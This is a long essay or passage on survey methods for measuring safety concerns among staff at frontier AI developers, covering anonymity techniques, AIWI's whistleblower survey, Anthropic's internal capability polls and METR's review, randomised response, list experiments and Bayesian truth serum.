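Mills (2026) reported on the mood at the two companies in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described a dangerous and widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. The two companies have thousands of staff, so these sources could be a small minority, or the few members of a worried majority who were willing to talk to a reporter. A good survey could show which by measuring the share of staff who are worried.

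Such a survey is hard to run because outsiders have no staff list for a frontier developer, whereas ESPAI's organisers could email a list of published authors. Outsiders have to find employees and confirm that they work there, without being able to tell afterwards who gave which answer. Almost any method that confirms employment more reliably also leaves a record of who took part. People who collect anonymous signatures for open letters have the same problem, but a survey also needs responses from the many staff who have only mild opinions and little reason to take any risk.

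### Checking employment without learning names

The simplest check is to invite only people whom the organisers or their friends already know. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin that supports people who want to raise concerns about frontier developers, did this in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, explained the method in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company, spread the links through its network and collected no names. It also put out a more public call for responses. Anyone can forward a link, but the bigger problem is that friends of a whistleblowing charity are unlikely to be typical of a company's staff. If nobody knows how many people saw the link, the organisers also can't calculate a response rate or how far non-response could have distorted the results.

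A stricter check is to send a code to the respondent's work email. The respondent types the code into the survey, and the organisers then delete the address. This is good proof of employment, but the employer runs the mail server, so the organisers can't delete its copy of the message. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said that people don't necessarily want to use a work address to confirm that they are taking a survey about whistleblowing. This probably puts off the more cautious people, whose answers matter most in a survey about fear.

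A survey can check that respondents are insiders by asking about something outsiders wouldn't know, such as the name of an internal tool. This leaves no trace on the employer's systems, but former employees and contractors can answer too. The answer to a good question also differs from company to company, so a correct answer reveals the respondent's employer. And someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not want to confirm even trivial internal details to a stranger.

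One-time tokens divide the work between two parties. A verifier checks that someone is an employee and hands over a random code, and a separate organiser accepts each code once without knowing who holds it. If the two compare records, the anonymity is gone. Cryptography can remove that danger with a *blind signature*, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. The verifier publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a secret number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number (all arithmetic is modulo N). The steps are then:

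1. The employee picks a random token m and a second random number r, and sends the verifier m × rᵉ, which disguises m.
2. The verifier confirms employment and returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. The employee divides by r and is left with mᵈ, the verifier's signature on a token that the verifier has never seen.

The organiser can check the signature but can't trace it, even with the verifier's help. The verifier still learns who asked for a token, so if only one person asks on a given day and one response arrives that evening, the timing links that person to the response. Tokens also don't protect respondents whose answers identify them.

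All of these compromises are better than being vague about who is in the sample. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited by 42%, and fear of losing equity by 40%. "AI worker" could describe someone who builds chatbots for a bank, so the 82% figure can't be applied to staff at frontier developers, although the same fears are plausible at OpenAI or Anthropic.

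### AIWI's survey of six developers

AIWI's 2026 survey, developed with Coventry University, combines several of these checks. The survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI says it doesn't compare or rank companies, so nobody gains by making an employer look better or worse. The university's ethics board approved the structure and the questions.

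The questions cover concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure, but not the probability of catastrophe. Good results would therefore show a lot about how far to trust other surveys of the same people, but less about what they think AI will do.

AIWI hosts the questionnaire on LimeSurvey, a survey platform, over an encrypted connection, and promises not to track IP addresses. It stores any contact details respondents leave separately from their answers. It also recommends using a personal device and a private network, and provides a code that people on a work laptop can scan to switch to their phone. This advice is sensible, but some staff may not feel safe using their personal phones either, after reports that OpenAI had checked those of dismissed researchers.

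To keep out impostors, AIWI relies on four checks:

- The route by which someone reached the survey gives a "first read" on their identity and employer.
- AIWI monitors "metadata on survey completion" and inconsistent patterns of navigation.
- Some questions ask for trivial details that only an insider would know.
- After collecting the data, AIWI looks for contradictory answers that suggest bad faith and removes them.

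The second check conflicts with the literal wording of two promises on the same page: "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection" at the top and "no data is being recorded" further down. AIWI probably means that it ignores network data such as IP addresses but looks at how long people take and how they move between pages, which would rarely identify anyone. Still, the survey is aimed at engineers, some of whom know a lot about security, and a contradiction this easy to find gives them a reason to close the page. A narrower promise, stating what AIWI keeps and for how long, would be more convincing.

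If the 2026 links are specific to a company, as the 2025 links were, AIWI can tell where respondents work even if they skip the question about their employer. The insider questions are also optional, so AIWI must either count people who skip them, and accept some impostors, or discard their responses, which makes the questions effectively mandatory.

AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. In July 2026 the newest entries on its *Publications* page were legal and policy analyses. Some figures are available from the 2025 survey, however. According to Koch, roughly half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, over 90% didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy that the respondents didn't know about. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers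 in AI — but asks a lot in return* adds that 100% were "not very" or "not at all" confident that government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Ganz and Koch don't say how many people that 100% represents. The percentages would fit a sample as small as eleven, since six out of eleven is 55% and ten out of eleven is just over 90%. They would also fit many larger samples, and the difference matters. If n people chosen at random all give the same answer, the share of the population that would answer differently could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

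1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With eleven respondents that is 24%, and with a hundred it is 3%. AIWI's respondents weren't chosen at random either, and the organisation campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so it has an interest in finding that staff feel unprotected. The finding that staff don't trust government to understand them is still believable, but it shouldn't be quoted as representative of all staff at frontier developers.

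### How a few answers can identify someone

Suppose a developer employs 1,500 researchers and a questionnaire asks for their team (ten options), how long they have worked there (five bands) and whether they manage anyone. There are 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 possible combinations of answers, or an average of 15 people for each, which seems fairly safe for anonymity.

Real companies are divided less evenly. A team of 40 averages four people per combination. If a tenth of that team are managers and a tenth have been at the company for more than five years, a respondent who ticks both boxes is probably the only person on the team who fits both descriptions. The group also shrinks if the employer knows who took part, perhaps from traffic on its own network. With a 20% response rate, the average group of 15 contains three respondents. If all three called the latest model unsafe, the employer knows what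 each of them thinks without matching answers to names. A written comment makes a respondent easier to identify, because the employer can compare it with years of everyone's messages.

To keep respondents anonymous, organisers can use broader categories, ask fewer background questions, and refuse to publish results for any group smaller than, say, ten. They also have to avoid publishing figures that reveal one person's answer by subtraction, such as one average for all 60 respondents and another for the 59 outside a particular team. These precautions all remove information, often the information outsiders most want, such as whether the people who train models are less worried than the people who test them for danger.

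Making questions about team and employer optional lets respondents control how identifiable they are. But people with unpopular opinions have the most reason to skip those questions, so the averages for each team or employer may leave them out.

### The 2021 survey

Something like this may have happened in May 2021, when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Bensinger directly contacted MIRI's researchers and some people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. The number invited is approximate because, for example, the contact at OpenAI posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and asked people to reply only if they fitted the description. Forty-four people answered, or about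 38%.

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. This outcome is broader than extinction, and one respondent complained that it might include a future far better than the present that could have been better still.

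On the second question, respondents who said they worked at OpenAI gave a median of 26% and a mean of about 21%, and those from MIRI gave a median of 70%. The seventeen people who did not name an employer gave a median of 35% and a mean of about 45%. If OpenAI staff with high estimates were more likely to hide where they worked, OpenAI's figures are too low, but there is no way to tell from the data whether they were. Nobody named DeepMind, so the survey provides no estimate for it.

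Bensinger warned that knowing the organiser's views might have influenced respondents' answers. An earlier survey, from August 2020, which left out OpenAI and DeepMind, found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse. That survey offered fourteen answer options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem normal. The two surveys also invited different people, so the difference in results can't be attributed to wording alone.

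The 2021 figures are now of historical interest. They come from a few dozen risk specialists surveyed before ChatGPT existed, only some of whom worked at a frontier developer.

### When the employer asks

A company that polls its own staff can easily verify that they work there. It can also reach people who would never open a link from a whistleblowing charity. Anthropic has used such polls to help decide whether a new model could replace one of its researchers. This matters for safety because AI that automates AI research could make progress much faster and harder to control. Anthropic's safety policy sets extra obligations for models with that level of capability.

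The best account of how one of these polls worked is the outside evaluator METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher (Anthropic's L4 grade) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially chose an answer other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

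METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Even the corrected result is weak, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as fifteen who saw no chance. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage, and recommended a larger sample. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

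METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards underrating the model. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is a tier in Anthropic's safety policy. Staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input into ruling that tier in or out, and the label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR classed this framing as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

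METR's criticism deserves weight partly because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not veto or redact it.

METR might have hoped that Anthropic's next poll would follow up with everyone, or with a random sample, regardless of their answers. If Anthropic questions only the people who gave alarming answers, follow-up can only make its figures more reassuring. In April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published account of a model and its tests), Anthropic reported a poll of 18 staff with no follow-up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work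 on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had the time before. They might well have, but nobody had tried a clarifying dialogue with the people who answered no.

Anthropic called the poll's results consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that the test should be whether the results rule out the model being a replacement, which they don't seem to do. His objection to the poll is sound, but Anthropic's verdict rested mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work with the model. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than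 twofold, because research also needs computing power. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, so the results of later polls may not be comparable.

This doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic answered dishonestly. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, although it had only summaries of them. But an employee who reads the opening line knows that an alarming answer could mean more safety work, and perhaps a later launch for a product that colleagues have spent months on. The employee may also expect a direct message asking for an explanation, since the first poll clearly wasn't anonymous to the people running it. An employee who wants stricter safeguards is instead tempted to overrate the model. 16 or 18 answers are too few to estimate either effect.

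It would help if an outsider collected the answers and gave the company only totals. Evaluators already get some access to staff. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) relied partly on an interview with a researcher and a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in. But Anthropic supplied this information, and it could review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

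### Who joins and who leaves

Even a perfectly anonymous survey with a 100% response rate would cover only current employees. Suppose half of 1,000 qualified candidates are seriously worried about AI, and 20% of the worried half would accept a job at a frontier developer, compared with 40% of the others. The company hires 100 worried people and 200 unworried ones, so a third of its staff are worried. If 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the rest then leave each year, the worried share falls to about 26% after three years. Repeated surveys would show a decline in concern even though nobody had changed their mind.

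There is some testimony that this happens, but nobody has measured it. In an online discussion, an OpenAI researcher wrote that "selective hiring is very real", that many people worried about existential risk refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The researcher said most of them left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The researcher knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had arguably been fired for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated. The comment appears to predate the dismissals of October 2026.

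The researcher also thought that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, and care more about money, pleasant co-workers and their families, like people in any other job. Another participant replied that this could hardly be the natural state of OpenAI, since many people there once held strong opinions about the danger. The participant added that if people with such opinions now avoid the company or feel pushed aside, the company has in effect filtered them out.

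This is one person's impression of a large company, and well-connected people can misjudge their colleagues. Bensinger, for example, predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome much like the one in the 2021 survey's first question. Of the 19 respondents who could be matched to that group, 11 gave more than 10%. If the OpenAI researcher is right, though, many staff would have no settled probability to report, and their answers would depend on how the questions were worded, as they did in ESPAI.

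Selection can also work in the other direction, because safety teams attract people who are already worried. A single average for all staff would hide such differences between teams.

Growth adds to the problem. The OpenAI researcher said the company had roughly doubled in size every year. When a company doubles in a year, at least half its staff are new, and after four such years the original employees make up at most one in sixteen. Two surveys a year apart could therefore differ mainly because they reached different people.

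Organisers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, or at least compare those hired in different years, to tell whether staff had changed their minds or been replaced by people with different views. They would also have to survey people who had left or turned down offers. Former employees are easier to reach and have less to lose, though some still hold shares. Current staff are harder to study because following individuals over time requires linking their answers across surveys, and asking when they joined makes them easier to identify.

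## Indirect questions and rewards for truthful answers

An employee who takes an anonymous survey still has to trust that nobody will trace the answers. Survey researchers have devised questions that require less trust, because an answer reveals little even to someone who knows who gave it. They have also tried paying people to be truthful. Nobody appears to have published results from using any of these methods with AI developers, so the evidence on how well they work comes from studies of voters, psychologists and people who played dice games online.

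### Randomised response

Warner proposed the oldest of these methods in *Randomized Response* (1965). Suppose some staff think their employer's latest model is unsafe (group A) and the rest don't (group B). Each respondent gets a spinner that points to A with probability p and otherwise to B. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" came from someone in group A whose spinner landed on A or someone in group B whose spinner landed on B.

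If π is the true share of people in group A, the chance of a "yes" is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p).

The researcher chose p and can count the "yes" answers. Writing λ̂ for their share and solving for π gives the estimate

π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

This is right on average if everyone follows the instructions. It fails at p = ½, where a "yes" is equally likely from both groups and so carries no information. The variance of λ̂ in a random sample of n people is λ(1 − λ)/n, and dividing λ̂ by 2p − 1 divides the variance by the square of that number:

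Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²).

In the last expression, π(1 − π)/n is the variance that a direct question would have, and the rest is noise from the spinner.

If the true share is 40% and the spinner has p = 0.75, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 45%, from which the formula recovers (0.45 − 0.25)/0.5 = 40%. With 400 respondents, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / (400 × 0.25)), or 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about four times as many people.

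In return, respondents get deniability. If an employer learned that an engineer had said "yes", it could raise its estimate of the chance that the engineer was in group A only from 40% to 67%. These figures, for a true share of 40%, show how the balance between privacy and precision changes with p.

| Chance that the spinner points to A | Chance that someone who says "yes" is in group A | Standard error with 400 respondents | Respondents needed to match 400 direct answers |
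|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 12.5 points | 10,400 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 5.0 points | 1,650 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 3.1 points | about 630 |
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 2.4 points | 400 |

The extra noise is worth accepting only if direct answers would be wrong. Warner worked out an example with 1,000 respondents and a true share of 60%, in which one in ten members of the group denies belonging to it when asked directly. The direct survey then underestimates the share by 6 percentage points on average. A spinner with p = 0.7 cuts the mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, to 40% of the direct survey's. A spinner with p = 0.6 gives a larger error than the direct survey with 1,000 respondents but a smaller one with 2,000, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias. These results assume that everyone who gets a spinner answers honestly.

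Repeating the question also weakens deniability. At p = 0.75, each "yes" triples the odds that the person is in group A. Three "yes" answers to three versions of the same question, with a fresh spin each time, would raise the employer's estimate from 40% to 95%. A questionnaire can therefore include only one or two such items on a subject.

Later versions don't use the spinner. In the *forced-response* version, respondents toss a coin. If it lands heads, they say "yes" whatever the truth, and if it lands tails, they answer honestly. In the *crosswise model*, respondents are asked the sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same.

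### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a total. The organisers divide respondents at random into two halves. One half sees, say, four ordinary statements and reports how many of them are true, without saying which. The other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Since the halves should otherwise be alike, the estimate is

π̂ = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

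If 150 staff report that an average of 1.8 out of four statements are true, and another 150 who see the same four plus a fifth report an average of 2.1, about 30% of staff agree with the fifth statement.

The weakness of this method is its imprecision. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and their answers to it are mixed up with four others. With n respondents in two equal halves, the variance is

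(π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (n − 1),

where V is the variance of the count of ordinary statements and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, took typical values from past studies (V = 0.75 and C = 0.025) and found a list experiment about 14 times as variable as a direct question. It would take 28,000 people to match a direct survey of 2,000. In the example with 300 staff, the standard error is about 10.5 points, so the 95% interval around that 30% runs from 9% to 51%.

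The method also fails to protect people at the extremes. Someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals the sensitive one, so they may say "four" instead. This is called the ceiling problem. The floor problem occurs when the embarrassing answer is "no", because a count of zero reveals it. Organisers can make both problems rarer by choosing ordinary statements that seldom go together, so that few people agree with all of them or none. They can also run two lists at once and add the sensitive statement to a different list for each half of the sample, so that everyone sees it once and the variance falls by about half.

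### Tests against known answers

Most studies of these methods compare them with a direct question and assume that whichever finds more people with the embarrassing answer is more accurate. A few studies have been able to check the results against the true answer.

In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had found only 44% of likely voters against it, so many people had apparently been unwilling to admit that they would vote "no". Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used public records to find people who had voted in 19 counties, and reached 2,655 of them by phone. The actual "no" vote in those counties was 65.3%, but only 30.5% of those asked directly said they had voted "no".

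Most respondents had first answered one or two indirect questions. The researchers used forced response, a list experiment and an *endorsement experiment*, in which everyone rated the state's governor but only some heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings among those who heard this indicate opposition to the amendment. The researchers weighted the sample to match the electorate, and the errors below are averages across the 19 counties.

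| Method | Error in the estimated "no" vote | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 24 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 15 points too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 7 points too high | Under 1% |
| Forced response | 4 points too high | 13% |

This is the best result that randomised response has had, but some respondents probably never tossed a coin. When interviewers asked how the first coin had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, though only about half should have. If the people who didn't toss a coin said "heads" and were otherwise typical, the estimated "no" vote drops to about 55%, which is still much more accurate than the estimate from the direct question.

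The coin flip also gave deniability to the wrong people. Respondents were told to say "yes" if the coin landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment, so anyone who said "no" was admitting the supposedly embarrassing vote, which was not voting for it. Deniability therefore can't explain why so many more people admitted it. Perhaps the coin flip made the interview feel safer. Or confused or wary people may have said "no" regardless of the question, which would have moved the estimate towards the truth by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for signs of this in the county results and found none.

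Researchers can't tell honest admissions from mistakes that happen to produce the right total just by comparing totals. They need to know the truth about each person, or at least be able to count false admissions. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) did this by giving people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. In one version the computer recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had lied to get the bonus. In the other, players predicted a roll, and the researchers used probability to estimate how many had lied about their predictions. Afterwards the researchers asked players whether they had cheated, either directly or using one of three randomised forms of the question.

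None of the three indirect methods did better than asking directly. Forced response didn't reduce misreporting, and neither did a version in which some people answer an unrelated question. With the crosswise model, more cheaters admitted to cheating, but so did more people who had played honestly. A study that looked only at the total number of admissions would have counted the false ones as a success too.

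False admissions matter most when the true share is small. In the crosswise model, or with Warner's spinner, people who answer at random add about half their share of the sample to the estimate. If 5% of staff hold a view and one respondent in five ticks a box without following the instructions, the estimate will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. The method would seem to have uncovered a hidden minority, but most of that minority would be people who had misread the question.

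The two studies may disagree because their settings were so different. In the Mississippi study, people spoke by phone to an interviewer from whom they had something to hide, and everyone practised the coin toss first. Respondents in the dice study were anonymous from the start and typically finished the survey in under seven minutes. A web survey of AI staff would be more like the dice study, though its respondents would have far more to lose.

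### How large the bias usually is

Indirect questions give noisier answers than direct ones, so they are worth using only when they remove enough bias to make up for the noise. To estimate that bias, Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on sensitive topics and compared each with a direct question about the same thing. The difference was usually under 10 percentage points. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8, while their answers about racial and religious prejudice showed almost no bias. In 98 of the studies, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

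These figures make it unlikely that surveys in general miss enormous amounts of dissent. But for most topics nobody knows the true answer, and a list experiment can mislead too, as it did in Mississippi. Researchers who found nothing may also have left their results unpublished.

Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias (the shading of answers that could embarrass or harm the respondent) requires four conditions. The respondent must have a person or organisation in mind, believe that it could work out the answer, believe that it would prefer a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An OpenAI engineer asked about a botched safety test could easily meet all four, with the employer in mind. The conditions are less obviously met when the engineer is asked for the probability of human extinction, because some executives have publicly given high figures themselves,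 and on a safety team the pressure may be to overstate the risk. Indirect questions are therefore better used to ask staff about their employer's conduct than about extinction risk, which an ordinary anonymous survey can probably ask about directly.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to pay people for honest answers even when nobody can check them. Respondents choose an answer and predict what percentage of the others will choose each option. The method, called *Bayesian truth serum*, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

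Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who choose answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who chooses k receives an information score of

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ).

They also receive a prediction score, the sum over all answers of x̄ₖ × log(yₖ / x̄ₖ), where yₖ is their own prediction. This score is highest when the predictions exactly match the result, so it works like the proper scoring rules used to pay forecasters. The total score is the sum of the two scores, sometimes with more weight on one.

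Suppose a survey asks staff whether they would have delayed their employer's latest model, and 30% say "yes". If the geometric means of the predictions are 20% for "yes" and 79% for "no", then everyone who said "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41 with natural logarithms. Everyone who said "no" scores log(0.70/0.79), or about −0.12.

The method rewards surprisingly common answers because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An engineer who would have delayed the model counts herself as one example, and might guess that 35% of colleagues agree. She expects those who disagree to guess lower, perhaps 15%, because they don't have her opinion as evidence. She therefore expects the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, so answering "yes" gives her the better expected score. By the same reasoning, a colleague who would not have delayed the model expects people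 to underestimate "no". Both do best by answering truthfully, and a minority opinion can score as well as a popular one.

The argument assumes that respondents start from similar background beliefs, that the sample is so large that one answer hardly changes the totals, and that everyone else answers truthfully. The last assumption is the most doubtful at a company where people are afraid. If almost everyone hides their doubts, so that only 3% say "yes" when people predicted 20%, an honest "yes" scores about −1.9.

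The method adds no noise to the answers, so it needs no larger sample than a direct question. However, researchers have to pay respondents, and respondents have to make the extra effort of predicting.

In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method on academic psychologists. They emailed 5,964 people at major American universities to ask whether they had ever used ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 (36%) responded. The survey was anonymous, so they could not pay individuals and instead promised donations to a charity of each person's choice. They told one randomly chosen group that the size of each donation would depend on how truthful the person's answers were, as measured by a scoring system published in *Science*. The control group's donations didn't depend on their answers.

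| Practice | Admitted in the control group | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made the most difference for practices that psychologists considered hard to defend. After correction for the number of comparisons, two of the ten differences were statistically significant, those for claiming to have predicted an unexpected result and for stopping data collection early. The rise in admitted falsification could have been due to chance. The payment also came with a reminder to be honest, and the study can't separate their effects, so asking people to tell the truth might have produced much of the increase without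 any payment.

The more dramatic results also depend on the psychologists' guesses about how many colleagues used each practice and how many of those would admit it. The researchers combined these guesses with the admissions and estimated the true rate of data falsification at about 9%, five times the share who admitted it. This is weak evidence for such a serious charge, because rumours about a few notorious cases could inflate everyone's guesses.

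Later critics focused on the wording. A "have you ever" question groups someone who did a thing once, years ago, with someone who does it in every paper. In the original team's follow-up with 133 people at a conference, about 64% of admissions were for "once or twice". A 2016 survey of German psychologists, which reworded the questions and defined prevalence differently, found that under 10% left out measures, a practice that about two-thirds of the Americans had admitted. A 2017 survey that repeated the original questions in Italy found 47.9%. Rewording the question thus changed the answers far more than the truth serum had.

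### Among a few thousand staff

A frontier developer may have 1,500 researchers. If 20% of them respond, the survey has 300 answers. With that many, Warner's method at p = 0.75 is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is biased by more than about 5 points. The threshold is about 10 points for a single list experiment and about 7 for a double one. Since the bias in past studies was usually under 10 points, a single list experiment is rarely a good choice here. Randomised response is better in theory, and engineers are probably more willing than most people to follow a coin-flipping procedure once they see why it works.

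Even then it would produce only one rough figure for the company. If 40% of staff are in the sensitive group, 300 answers give a 95% interval from about 29% to 51%. That would be enough to tell whether the two dozen worried people who spoke to a reporter in November belonged to a small minority or a large one, but not to compare the safety team with everyone else. In a poll of 16 people, like Anthropic's, the noise would be too large for any result to be informative.

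None of these methods helps with people who never open the survey or who have deceived themselves. They do protect people whose job details reveal who they are, because respondents can deny holding the opinion even if their employer identifies them.

A usable item on risk could follow Warner's original design, with two coins in place of the spinner:

> Group A is everyone who believes that their employer has publicly understated the risks of its most capable model. Group B is everyone else. Toss two coins where nobody else can see them. If at least one lands heads, the selected group is A. If both land tails, the selected group is B. Are you in the selected group?

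The chance of at least one head is 0.75, so the size of group A is estimated by subtracting 0.25 from the share of "yes" answers and dividing the result by 0.5. Real coins are better than a button on the page, because a website could record the outcome. Respondents should first practise on a group that includes all of them, such as people over sixteen. About 75% should then say "yes", and a result well below that would show that many had not followed the instructions. The check is crude. If one in ten of 300 people answered at random, the expected figure would fall only to 72.5%, which is within the range of chance.

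A question about motive carries less danger and more embarrassment, so the truth serum suits it better:

> Suppose your shares in the company became worthless tomorrow and your salary stayed the same. Would you still expect to be working here in a year? What percentage of your colleagues do you think will answer "yes"?

The organisers would give to charity according to the scores, as in the survey of psychologists. A donation can outweigh mild embarrassment, but not the fear of losing shares worth $2 million, so the survey would still need the usual anonymity protections. Answers about an imaginary future are also unreliable, and someone who says "no" may just need the money for a mortgage. The predictions would be useful even if the donations had no effect. If 70% of staff said they would stay but predicted that only 40% of their colleagues would, they would be either judging each other's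 motives too harshly or describing their colleagues more honestly than themselves.

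## Interviews with developers

An interviewer can ask what a developer means by "catastrophe" and follow up when an answer sounds like a prepared company statement, whereas a survey only collects answers to questions written beforehand. Interviews are therefore the best way to hear developers explain their reasons, including why they build something they consider dangerous. They are unreliable for estimating how many developers hold an opinion, although published interview studies usually report counts.

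The most useful recent example is a study led by Severin Field, who had earlier run the questionnaire behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In August and September 2025, Field interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI automating AI research. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Field (2026) revisited the results in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and drew policy conclusions from them.

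### Access and sampling

Political scientists have long interviewed people who are busy, guarded and hard to reach. *Conducting Intensive Interviews and Elite Interviews* (Hochschild, 2009) distinguishes long interviews with people chosen at random, or in some other way that ignores who they are individually, from "elite" interviews with people chosen for their identity or position. Research on frontier developers needs both. Perhaps a dozen people know why OpenAI released a model on a certain date, and a random sample of staff would miss most of them. A study of what OpenAI's engineers think about risk does need a random sample, because those dozen people would not represent the engineers.

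The company's press office can arrange interviews with executives, but it chooses who speaks. Cold emails avoid that, but many people refuse. Vael Gates used them in early 2022 for the largest study of this kind, with 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 of the 97 at random from submissions to two machine learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) says that interviewees were paid, and that a friendly manner, a Stanford post and familiarity with the technical arguments probably helped. Gates suspects that interviewers need to be "decently 'in-group'" for such conversations. Most of the 97 were academics and all of them spoke before ChatGPT existed, so their opinions are out of date, but no later study has matched the sampling.

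Referral works better with frontier staff because a colleague can vouch for the interviewer, but it also tends to keep a study within one circle of friends. Field invited 182 people through three routes. Ten of the 25 who took part came through referrals and professional contacts, including people Field knew from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Another eight came from conference workshops and papers. Field asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, an easy precaution that probably helped. A study has stayed inside one circle if interviewees soon start recommending the same people, or if participants the interviewer didn't know turn out to live together.

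Smaller studies have relied even more on the interviewers' own contacts. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former staff of leading AI companies in March 2024, all from their own professional networks. They acknowledge that these five best represent researchers who expect fast progress. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts and is not meant to represent anyone else, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand how a group thinks.

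### Twenty out of twenty-five

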